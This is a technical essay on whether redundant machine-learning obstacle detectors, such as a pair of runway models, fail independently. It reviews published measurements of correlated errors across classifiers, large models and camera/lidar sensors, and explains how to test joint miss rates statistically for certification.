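Weather and scene are hard to classify in the traditional analysis. Low sun and wet concrete hardly count as particular risks, because they don't damage anything, and they aren't development mistakes either. The Certification Management Team describes how a development mistake can stay hidden until certain inputs or operating conditions trigger it. The grey crate is a similar case, because both models contain the weakness from the start and the same dusk landing triggers it in both. An applicant should therefore add the difficult conditions in the ODD to the questionnaire.

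Delseny and colleagues show how hard it is to write a requirement that specifies what a pedestrian is. One dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person who goes on foot, which excludes wheelchair users, and "person" is no easier to define. They conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set can't replace a specification, because it contains only some of the possible cases. Either way, two models that learn from the same dataset share part of what defines their task, even if each team received its own requirements document. If the dataset is split between the teams, their images are still labelled under the same rules.

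A very small shared gap can break the requirement. Suppose the annotators treated objects under a tarpaulin as part of the background, and such an object lies on the runway in 1 of every 20,000 encounters. If both models always miss these objects, they will both miss the same obstacle in at least 5 of every 100,000 encounters, five times the number allowed. Each model's own miss rate barely changes. A test with 3,000 encounters has an 86% chance of including none of these objects. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the test would count the missing alerts as correct.

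### What identical copies can catch

A developer could also run the same model on two processors, which is simpler than training a second model. The second copy repeats the model's errors, but it can reveal random hardware faults. If radiation flips a bit in one processor, the other still calculates the right result, and the two outputs differ. In its catalogue of safety architectures, *SafeDSE* (2026) assigns replication to random faults and diverse redundancy to systematic faults, which are built into the design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites the systematic faults of learned components as a reason to combine different algorithms or sensors.

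Duplication can work very well against the faults it is meant for. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) designed a neural-network chip for satellites, where radiation is much stronger than on the ground. In its safe mode, two halves of the chip's arithmetic circuits perform the same calculation, slightly offset in time so that one disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If the chip detects an error, it recovers by itself. The engineers simulated two effects of radiation, brief voltage spikes in the logic and flipped bits in the storage elements, by injecting faults into a model of the circuit's individual logic gates.

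The safe mode reduced the number of faulty executions by 96%, a figure that measures prevented failures, not just detection. Duplication accounts for only part of this reduction, because the chip also has error-correcting codes on its memory interface and three copies of its controller, whose failure could affect both halves. Compared with the unprotected chip, the safe mode reduces throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%.

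Results like these depend on which faults the engineers inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a study of a graphics processor, using more than three million simulator hours, in which single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. A test that flips only one bit at a time would therefore leave out most of the patterns that occurred in that study. Comparing two copies can reveal any pattern of wrong bits, as long as the copies differ.

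Even perfect hardware would barely reduce the number of obstacles the runway detector misses. Suppose that in a million encounters, hardware faults cause 1 missed obstacle and the model's own errors cause 1,000. Preventing 96% of the hardware-related misses would lower the total from 1,001 to just over 1,000.

A system for factory robots has a similar limitation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use two processors with separate memory and power, each of which runs its own detection of people near the robot. They injected four faults and measured how long the system took to notice:

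| Injected fault | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| AI accelerator stops responding | 2 ms |
| Voltage drop | 38 ms |
| Status signal from the other processor is lost | 52 ms |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms |

The last of these times is long because the system waits two seconds to avoid false triggers. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second would travel 140 metres in those two seconds. Huang and colleagues report these times but not what share of faults the system detects, and none of the four faults is a failure of the detector to detect a person.

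Running identical copies of a model can reveal hardware faults that running different models would miss. If two processors perform the same calculation in the same order and with the same rounding, their outputs must match to the last bit, so any difference indicates a fault. Two different models often disagree slightly even when both work properly, so a comparator must allow small differences and will miss hardware faults with small effects. A developer who wants the benefits of both approaches could run two different models on two processors each, for a total of four processors.

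Powerful accelerators such as graphics processors generally don't come with full redundancy, so *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests using a smaller accelerator with less precise arithmetic as a cheaper check for large deviations in the main one's predictions. This may be a good way to detect a broken chip. But if the small accelerator runs a simplified copy of the same network, it will probably miss most of the obstacles that the original misses.

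### What each kind of dissimilarity leaves shared

To protect against the model's own errors, the redundant items have to differ in ways that affect those errors. Delseny and colleagues list five kinds of dissimilarity and the weakness that each addresses. The last column adds what the runway models could still have in common:

| What differs | Weakness it addresses | What the models can still share |
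|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy training data | Labelling rules, conditions missing from both datasets, camera and scene |
| Type of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network | Vulnerabilities of one type of model | Training images, labels, camera and scene |
| Implementation framework | Faults caused by the framework | The trained model and all its errors |
| Inputs, from different sensors | Local weaknesses of the ML component | Labels, written requirement, and scenes that are hard for both sensors |
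| Hardware | Hardware failures | The trained model and all its errors |

Running a model on different frameworks and hardware does not correct errors it has learned. The Certification Management Team describes the same limit for conventional software, where different compilers protect against compiler errors but not against mistakes in the source code or the requirements.

Using a different type of model is hard. Delseny and colleagues point out that developers generally choose machine learning for tasks that no other method does as well, and the choice within machine learning is often narrow too. For example, a decision tree that works directly on camera pixels would probably miss too many obstacles to be a good backup. The second model is therefore likely to be another neural network, which may have similar difficulties.

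To address shared training data, *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests giving each network a different subset of the data or different random starting weights. It describes such groups of networks as combining models that make independent errors. That seems too optimistic as a general claim, because a condition missing from the full dataset is also missing from every subset. Experiments are needed to determine how much these measures reduce the correlation between the networks' errors.

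Using different inputs, such as images from the thermal camera in the earlier example, looks like the most promising option for the runway models, because it can change which encounters are difficult for each model. But the developers can easily reintroduce a common cause during training. To save work, they might label the ordinary camera's images and copy the labels to the matching thermal images. If the annotators couldn't see an animal in a dark photograph, it will also be missing from the thermal labels, and the thermal model may learn to ignore the animals it was meant to detect.

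Morikawa and Matsubara propose using three or more redundant learned components, which can differ in their inputs and functions, or in their models, training data and development teams. They point out that ISO 26262 treats three or more independent faults as a "safe fault", which needs no further safety measures. Wrong outputs from three such components might therefore qualify if the components work independently. But differences in design don't establish independence, because the same encounters may still be difficult for all three components.

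Separate teams may produce similar designs. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) calls it a common pitfall to confuse independent development with design diversity, because nothing forces separate teams to make different choices. The Certification Management Team wants diversity to target a particular weakness. The applicant should state what differs between the models, what stays the same, and which mistakes they could still share.

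A description of how the models differ gives good reasons to expect fewer joint failures, because each relevant difference removes one way for the models to fail together. The size of the reduction depends on how many joint failures happened that way, and no design document contains that number. Delseny and colleagues list how to assess dissimilarity among the open challenges.

Suppose two copies of a runway model both miss the same 10 obstacles in every 100,000, 9.5 of them because a visible-light camera can't pick out the obstacle at dusk. One team changes the training data, model type, framework and hardware, which eliminates every joint miss except those at dusk, so the new pair still misses 9.5 in 100,000. Another team changes only one model's sensor, which eliminates the joint misses at dusk. Its pair misses 0.5 in 100,000 and meets the requirement, although its models differ in only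 one row of the table, compared with four for the first team's.

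## How strongly do the errors of separately trained models coincide?

To find out how much a difference between two models reduces their joint failures, researchers have to run both on the same inputs and count the inputs on which both fail. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) did this with pairs of small image classifiers in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They measured the same error correlation ρ that determines the joint miss rate of the runway models.

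### Changing one thing at a time

They used two standard sets of tiny images. EMNIST contains handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines. The basic network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns. For some pairs, one network had a third such layer, used a different recipe for drawing its random starting weights, or learned from a separate half of the training images. They trained each combination ten times and averaged the results:

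| What differs within the pair | EMNIST: ρ | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: ρ | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deliberate | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Recipe for starting weights | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.74 | 72.2% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights had practically no effect on the correlation. Training on separate images lowered it, but it stayed near 0.6 even for the most dissimilar pairs, and statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

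Training on separate data lowered the correlation between errors, but it also lowered accuracy, so joint failures did not become less frequent. The joint failure formula estimates that two letter networks are both wrong on about 6.5% of letters, whether they share training images or not. On CIFAR10, separate data raises the joint error rate from about 22% to 26%. If an applicant reported only the correlation, these results would look like an improvement.

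The drop in accuracy is odd. Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network learned from only half of the images, to keep the comparison fair. A network can't become less accurate because its partner saw different images. Perhaps the networks with separate data had fewer images each after all. If so, some of the fall in correlation may come from less accurate networks rather than from different images.

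### Do equally difficult inputs give independent errors?

In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, errors coincide because some inputs are harder than others, and among equally hard inputs they should be unrelated. Gottschalk and colleagues looked for this pattern. They measured how unsure each network was about an image, using the entropy of its output probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. They added the two networks' values and sorted the images into eight equal groups. For the pairs that differ in all three respects, the correlations were:

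| Group | EMNIST: ρ | CIFAR10: ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 8 (least confident) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

So errors did not become independent in any group. When both networks were confident and one made an error, the other almost always did too.

This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, since confidence is not the same as difficulty. A carelessly written "a" that looks exactly like an "o" makes both networks confident and wrong, so it is counted among the easy images. A wrong label has the same effect. But the result is a problem for a common design in which a system accepts its models' outputs when they are confident and requests help when they aren't, because a second network is least likely to catch the confident errors.

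### Training networks to fail on different inputs

Since ordinary training leaves errors correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train the correlation away. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Whenever network A gives a wrong answer, the penalty is

−log(1 − q)

where q is the probability that network B assigns to the same wrong answer, and the rule applies in the other direction too. If A mistakes a "g" for a "q" and B gives "q" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 2.3. If B gives it 10%, the penalty is 0.1. A weight λ determines how much the penalty counts compared with ordinary accuracy.

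At a moderate weight of 7.5, this helped a little. The correlation on EMNIST fell to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. In the least confident group of letters, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07, still too high to pass the test for independence. In the most confident groups, it stayed at about 1. At the highest weight, 200, the correlation dropped below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

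With five networks, the published figures also show how often the whole group failed:

| Training on EMNIST | Mean ρ | Mean accuracy of one network | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no penalty | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 63% | 93% | 64% |
| Independent errors, by calculation | 0 | 91% | over 99.99% | 99% |

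(The paper's own table gives 96% instead of 99% for three of five independent networks, which doesn't follow from its formula at this accuracy.)

Without the penalty, a majority vote of five networks was hardly better than one network. The heavy penalty lowered the correlation mainly by making some networks much less accurate. One kept an accuracy of 91%, while another fell to 39%. Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised the correlation directly. This even produced negative correlations, but it improved the networks' combined performance less than the other penalty did.

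The penalty would work differently for a runway detector, which has only two possible answers. B could avoid A's wrong answer only by giving the right one, so the penalty would amount to extra training on the obstacles that A misses. That seems sensible, but it can't help B detect a crate that isn't visible.

### Different views as toy sensors

In the experiments described so far, both networks saw the same image. In a further experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues turned three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles, flattened each view into an image, and trained five networks, each on one angle.

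The mean correlation was only 0.24, and combining the networks now improved accuracy. The best single network was right on 82% of digits, and the five combined were right on 89%. At least one network was right on 97% of digits. With independent networks of the same accuracy, that figure would have been 99.9%, so all five failed together about thirty times as often as independent networks would have. The penalty brought no further gain.

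The comparison with the letters is loose because the digits are a different task with far fewer training images. The views also only partly resemble real sensors, since all five are the same kind of image and come from one clean digital object. A camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) respond to different physical properties, so their errors could be less correlated than the errors here. But real sensors also operate in the same fog and may share a clock, a power supply and a mounting bracket, none of which exist in the toy version. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't apply directly to such sensors.

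### What happens when errors are rare

The networks above are wrong far more often than any safety-critical detector could be. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested more accurate ones on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their networks store each weight in one or two bits so that they run fast on a small chip. Some were fully connected, the simplest kind of network, and others convolutional. Doran and Reif report how often each pair agreed on the right digit on 10,000 test images, and the joint error rate follows from that. The next table combines their results with those for CIFAR10 and EMNIST, for pairs that share their training images and are of the same type:

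| Pair | Each wrong on | Both wrong on | Expected if independent | Ratio | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 28% | 22% | 7.7% | 3 | 0.73 |
| EMNIST, convolutional | 9% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 8 | 0.71 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.6% and 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.024% | 52 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.002% | 117 | 0.53 |

As the networks get better, ρ stays roughly the same, but joint errors exceed the rate that independence would predict by a much larger factor. This pattern may not hold generally, because the tasks differ and the last row is based on only 24 images. It still suggests that developers can't expect correlation to disappear as errors become rare.

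A second convolutional network was at least as good a backup for a convolutional network as a fully connected one, despite the fully connected network's greater difference in architecture. The second convolutional network was wrong on 57% of the digits that the first got wrong, and the fully connected network was wrong on 60% of them. Between the fully connected and convolutional networks, ρ is only about 0.3, but it is misleadingly low because one model is much weaker than the other.

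A comparator would not have caught most of these errors either. On 21 of the 24 digits that both convolutional networks got wrong, they gave the same wrong digit. If each had picked a wrong digit at random, they would have agreed on about three.

Doran and Reif also trained two identical networks on separate halves of the data. Combined, they classified 99.57% of digits correctly, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the data, so the redundancy only made up for the accuracy lost by splitting the data. Rotating the image worked better in a small test, where all 11 images of an "8" that one network had misclassified were classified correctly at some angle. But nobody would know the right angle in advance, and rotating a digit can also make a correct answer wrong.

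Both studies are early, their networks are tiny by today's standards, and digit recognition is not a safety-critical task. Their results are enough to reject the assumption that separately trained networks fail independently, but not enough to estimate ρ for a modern runway detector.

### How to compare models of different accuracy

Researchers who compare current models rarely report ρ. The obvious alternative, counting how often two models are both right or both wrong, mostly measures accuracy. In an example from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently still match on 90.5% of items.

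*Error consistency*, κ, corrects for this. If c_obs is the observed share of matches and c_exp the share expected from independent errors,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of inputs. If this happens on 91% of inputs instead, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When both models have the same error rate, κ equals ρ. Otherwise, κ is somewhat closer to zero.

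Both measures treat two different wrong answers as a match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the possible answers. CAPA's chance level assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so a trick option that attracts all the models counts as similarity between them.

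ρ or κ is the right measure for a system in which either model can raise the alert, but the important measure for a comparator is how often two wrong outputs agree.

### Large vision models

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about photographs. The models came from eight families, each sharing an architecture and training method. On about 20,000 questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, while independent errors would have a correlation of 0. These models have billions of parameters and come from different developers, yet their correlations are similar to those of the tiny classifiers.

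Combining the 17 models therefore adds little. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy gave 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. By one statistical measure, the 17 models contained about as much separate information as three independent ones. All 17 were wrong on 1.1% of the questions. If their errors were independent and they had their published accuracies, that would happen less than once in 100 billion questions. Some of the questions they all missed may have bad reference answers, however.

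Repeated runs of a single model are a useful reference point because the model's output is partly random. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision models each traced coloured paths in 300 images three times. Between runs of the same model, κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours in 42 to 74% of cases, although a great many sequences were possible. Rerunning the same model is therefore a poor form of redundancy.

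A human backup differs from a model much more than a second model does. *LAION-C* (2025) compares the errors of large vision models and people on images unlike those the models learned from, and reports values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45. These values are lower than those between most models but still above zero, so a pilot who looks out of the window is a valuable second detector, though not an independent one.

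### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The largest comparisons concern language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On another, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well the CV matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. The correlation between the models' deviations from human ratings was roughly 0.65, compared with 0 expected by chance.

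Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models. Accuracy had the larger effect on Helm, where agreement on wrong answers rose by about 2 percentage points when two models came from the same company and by more than 13 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models, but they may share an origin that neither company has disclosed. An applicant who bought both models and relied on the suppliers' names would have counted them as dissimilar.

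Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which has a chance level of 0. They sorted 130 language models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate bands.

Question difficulty is a less worrying explanation for the trend, but probably not a sufficient one. Good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors concentrate on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, where any good model would choose the same answer. Goel and colleagues checked part of this explanation and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity. Neither group has shown that greater capability *causes* more similar errors.

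Smaller studies mostly agree, but some are weak evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter chance level that accounts for each model's preference for certain wrong options. GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model were both wrong on 15 of 46 difficult science questions and chose the same wrong answer on 10 of those 15 (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance. For the largest Claude model, the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

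*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. However, forecasting questions overstate how strongly errors coincide, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

This similarity makes majority voting less effective. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Correlation is probably not the only reason, because weak models also voted. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that doesn't help in an exam, because nobody knows which model to believe. A runway system in which any model can raise the alert would benefit from the one that is right, but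 it would also produce more false alerts.

Two models can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated. For example, if two models each fail on 10% of inputs, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between their failures, and their successors each fail on 1% with ρ = 0.7, the joint failure rate falls nearly eightfold, from 5.5% to 0.7%. Almost all of the gain comes from the individual models. Adding a second model reduces failures by a factor of 1.8 in the old pair, but only 1.4 in the new one. Better models therefore make a system safer while weakening the argument for relying on redundancy.

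How far this applies to runway detectors is uncertain, because language models learn from largely the same text, while two detectors can learn from separate images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes more widespread error correlations among language models than among image classifiers, and attributes this to the language models' more similar architectures. Two detectors that start from the same pre-trained weights may be more like the language models.

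### Cameras and lidars

Instead of improving the models, engineers can use different sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that if engineers count misses and ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there) separately, each kind of error should be nearly independent across sensors. "Nearly" means that joint errors occur at most c times as often as under independence, for some modest number c. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras miss objects, whereas lidar reports ghosts because particles in the air reflect its beam. The argument is based on physics, without measurements.

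Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data that can test it. They ran one detector that uses only cameras and another that uses only lidar on the same recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset, and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. From their published shares, one can calculate how far the misses coincide:

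| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 19% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 31% | 20% | 13% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% | 35% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 62% | 58% | 48% | 0.51 |
| All | 54% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because an object counts as found only if its predicted position overlaps sufficiently with the true one, and a camera is bad at judging distance. Even so, the two sensors clearly don't fail independently. The weather argument leaves out distance, which is a common cause of misses for both sensors because a far object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses.

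The camera found two thirds of the objects that the lidar missed close to the car, but only 6% of those it missed beyond 50 metres. An aircraft needs its second sensor most at long range, because it has to detect an obstacle early enough to abort the landing.

The benefit of pairing sensors also depends on the kind of object. The camera was the only sensor to find 17% of the traffic cones, but this was true for only 3% of the trucks. Pairing can therefore help detect small debris on the runway but add little for a parked vehicle. These figures apply to one pair of detectors, and Cao and colleagues stress that they change with the pair.

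### Which kind of difference helps most?

Arranged by what differs, the results look like this:

| What differs | Task | Correlation of errors (ρ or κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs of one model) | Tracing paths | 0.64–0.96 |
| Starting weights or architecture | Letters, small photographs | 0.71–0.74 |
| Training images | Letters, small photographs | 0.57–0.66 |
| Model family | Questions about photographs | 0.53, against 0.67 within a family |
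| Angle of view | Three-dimensional digits | 0.24 |
| Sensor | Objects on the road | 0.16–0.51, depending on distance |

Values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the three lowest values in the table all come from models that received different inputs. If only the network or its training data changes, both models still receive the same image, so for the runway pair a second kind of sensor looks like a better choice than a second architecture.

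Whether it would be good enough depends on how one extrapolates from the driving data. The runway pair can tolerate a ρ of only 0.009, and ρ was 0.16 even for the nearest objects. If that value also held for models that miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, the pair would miss about 16 in 100,000, which is 16 times the limit. However, joint misses within 10 metres were only 1.8 times as frequent as under independence. If that ratio held instead, as assumed in the 2017 argument, the pair would miss about 2 in a million and easily meet the requirement.

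The evidence doesn't settle which extrapolation is right. With a single sensor, ρ stayed high as networks improved, and the ratio climbed to over 100. With two sensors, ρ fell steadily at shorter distances, where both detectors do better, and the ratio stayed below 2. The two-sensor result supports the more optimistic extrapolation, but the lowest miss rates in that data are 16 to 19%, more than a hundred times those of the runway models.

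At much lower miss rates, causes that hardly show in such data can account for most joint misses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two causes that undermine redundancy between sensors. Software faults can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and calibration faults can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. If such a fault made both runway models miss the obstacle in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, that would be ten times the number of misses allowed. In the driving data, the same fault would add only 0.01 percentage points to a joint miss rate of 5%, which is too little to notice.

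## How is independence of errors tested, and how much data does it take?

To estimate how often a particular pair of runway models will miss the same obstacle, an applicant has to run both models on the same encounters and count the joint misses, because published correlations don't give the rate for that pair. Joint misses should be so rare, though, that a realistic test contains few or none.

### Setting up the test

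The team writes down what counts as a failure before either model processes a test encounter, so that it can't pick the definition that gives the result it prefers. Suppose that in each of five encounters, model A raises no alert and model B raises one a fifth of a second after the last safe moment to abort the landing. These are five joint failures if a late alert counts as a failure, and none if it doesn't.

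Both inference models then process the same encounters, which must be new to both models and representative of those expected in service. If the models use different sensors, the team has to record from both sensors at the same time, because separate recordings can't show whether fog that degrades the camera image also degrades the thermal image.

The requirement allows one joint miss in 100,000 encounters, and a single mistake in the reference answers can account for that one miss. For example, if an annotator marks a shadow as an obstacle and both models correctly ignore it, that counts as a joint miss. Staged encounters largely avoid this problem because the team knows what it put on the runway.

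Each encounter belongs in one of four cells. Suppose the test has 100,000 encounters, each model misses 100 obstacles, and five of these misses coincide:

| | B misses | B detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| A detects | 95 | 99,805 | 99,900 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The joint miss rate is 5 in 100,000. The product of the two single rates is 1 in a million, so independent models would share 0.1 misses in a test of this size, and the observed number is 50 times that. The error correlation is

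ρ = (0.00005 − 0.000001) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.05

This pair misses five times as many obstacles as the requirement allows.

### Is the overlap more than chance?

The usual test of independence is the *chi-squared test*. It compares the count in each cell with the count expected under independence and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For a two-by-two table, this equals n · ρ², where n is the number of encounters. The table above gives about 240, and any value over 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gottschalk and colleagues used this test on their image classifiers. It suited their data because their letter networks made so many errors that even independent networks would have shared about 500.

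The chi-squared test is an approximation, and a common rule of thumb is that every cell should have an expected count of at least 5. For the runway pair, the expected count in the cell for shared misses is 0.1. If the two models shared a single miss, χ² would be about 8, with a nominal probability of 0.4%, and the team would reject independence. But two independent models would share at least one miss in about one of every ten tests.

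*Fisher's exact test* avoids this error. It takes the number of misses by each model as given and calculates how likely each overlap is if chance alone decides which encounters they fall on. It is like marking 100 balls out of 100,000 and then drawing 100 at random. The probability of drawing exactly k marked balls is

P(k) = C(100, k) · C(99,900, 100 − k) / C(100,000, 100)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability of at least one shared miss is 9.5%, and that of at least two is 0.5%. Five or more would happen less than once in 10 million tests, so five joint misses clearly refute independence.

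These probabilities are one-sided, so they count only overlaps that are too large. This is appropriate because only positive dependence makes joint failures more likely than under independence, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves.

Finding no significant overlap doesn't establish independence. Both tests assume the models are independent and look for evidence against it, so a shortage of data favours the applicant. The pair with the grey crate at dusk misses 10 obstacles in 100,000 together, ten times too many, yet it has a 74% chance of no joint miss in a test with 3,000 encounters. The team would then report no evidence of dependence, and a smaller test would make that report more likely. Even with 100,000 encounters, a pair with twice the permitted joint miss rate has a 41% chance of sharing no more than one miss, which Fisher's test would not flag.

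A very large test can mislead in the other direction, by rejecting independence for a pair of models that meets the requirement. Suppose two models share 40 misses in 10 million encounters, where independence predicts 10. Fisher's test would decisively reject independence, but the joint miss rate would be only 4 in a million, comfortably within the requirement.

### An upper limit on joint misses

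It is therefore more useful to ask how high the joint miss rate could be, given the results. The exact 95% upper limit after k joint misses in n encounters is the rate p at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k

This reverses the burden of proof. Gottschalk and colleagues set up their direct test of an automated car in the same way, starting with the hypothesis that the car is too dangerous and requiring data to refute it. The smaller the test, the harder it is for the applicant to refute the starting hypothesis.

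For 100,000 encounters with 100 misses by each model, the results look like this:

| Joint misses | ρ | Chance of at least this many if independent | 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 100% | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 10% | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.5% | 6.3 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.049 | under 1 in 10 million | 10.5 in 100,000 |

No result in the table is enough to show that the pair meets the requirement. Even with no joint misses and a slightly negative measured correlation, the true joint miss rate could still be three times the allowed rate, with a ρ of about 0.03. The same test can, however, show that a pair breaks the requirement. After five joint misses, the 95% lower confidence limit on the joint miss rate is about 2 in 100,000, which is above the allowed rate.

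The team should also fill in a table for each operating condition. In the earlier example, 10% of landings were at dusk, and each model missed 0.05% of obstacles by day and 0.55% at dusk. Even if the misses are independent within each condition, both models miss the same obstacle 3.3 times in a million instead of once, because both get worse at dusk. If 30% of landings are at dusk, the figure rises to 9.3 in a million, just inside the limit, although the models haven't changed.

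Separate tables can show whether dusk explains the overlap. In 10,000 dusk encounters, models that are independent at dusk would share about 0.3 misses. If all five joint misses occurred at dusk, the models probably share a narrower weakness, such as grey objects on wet concrete. But smaller tables give weaker limits. If the 10,000 dusk encounters contain no joint miss, the joint miss rate at dusk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A team that checks 20 conditions at 95% confidence each should expect about one misleading result, so it needs a stricter confidence level for each condition.

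As with a single model, encounters filmed on the same day may not count as separate trials. If the team films 100 encounters on each of 1,000 days, a standard correction divides the number of encounters by

1 + (m − 1) · r

where m is the number of encounters per day and r is the correlation between results from the same day. With 100 encounters a day and an r of only 0.05, the 100,000 encounters are worth about 17,000.

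A test without joint misses contains no information about r, because r has to describe joint misses. Resampling whole days, another common correction, doesn't help, because every resample also contains zero joint misses. The cautious alternative is to count each day as one trial. After 1,000 days without a joint miss, the team can say that joint misses occur on at most 3 days in 1,000, provided the days are independent.

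### Why testing for independence saves nothing

If the applicant may simply *assume* independence, very little data is enough. Each model then has to miss no more than √(1/100,000) of obstacles, or 1 in 316. For n redundant items and a tolerable system failure rate p_tol, Gottschalk and colleagues give the number of failure-free trials per item as

N = ln(n/α) / p_tol^(1/n)

The n in the logarithm splits the accepted risk α among the separate tests. For the runway pair at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,200 encounters for each model. (Models that miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of both getting through without a miss, so in practice the tests would have to be longer.)

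Without the independence assumption, the zero-failure bound requires about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. Testing the pair as one system requires the same number, because a joint miss is a failure of that system. An applicant who collects enough data to justify assuming independence can therefore verify the pair directly, without the assumption.

A different statistic doesn't solve this problem. To meet the requirement, model B may miss at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles that model A misses. Showing this takes about 300 obstacles that A missed and B detected. Since A misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles, the team needs about 300,000 encounters to collect them.

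A pair with independent errors still has a 26% chance of failing the test by having at least one joint miss in 300,000 encounters. If the team plans for 475,000 encounters and allows one joint miss, the chance of failing falls to 8%.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same general conclusion by calculating how many trials it takes to show that ρ is no larger than the failure rate of a single item, p_sub = √p_tol. Their result is

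N ≈ z² / p_tol

where z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence level. This again requires about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The conclusion is right, but applicants shouldn't use the formula to plan a test.

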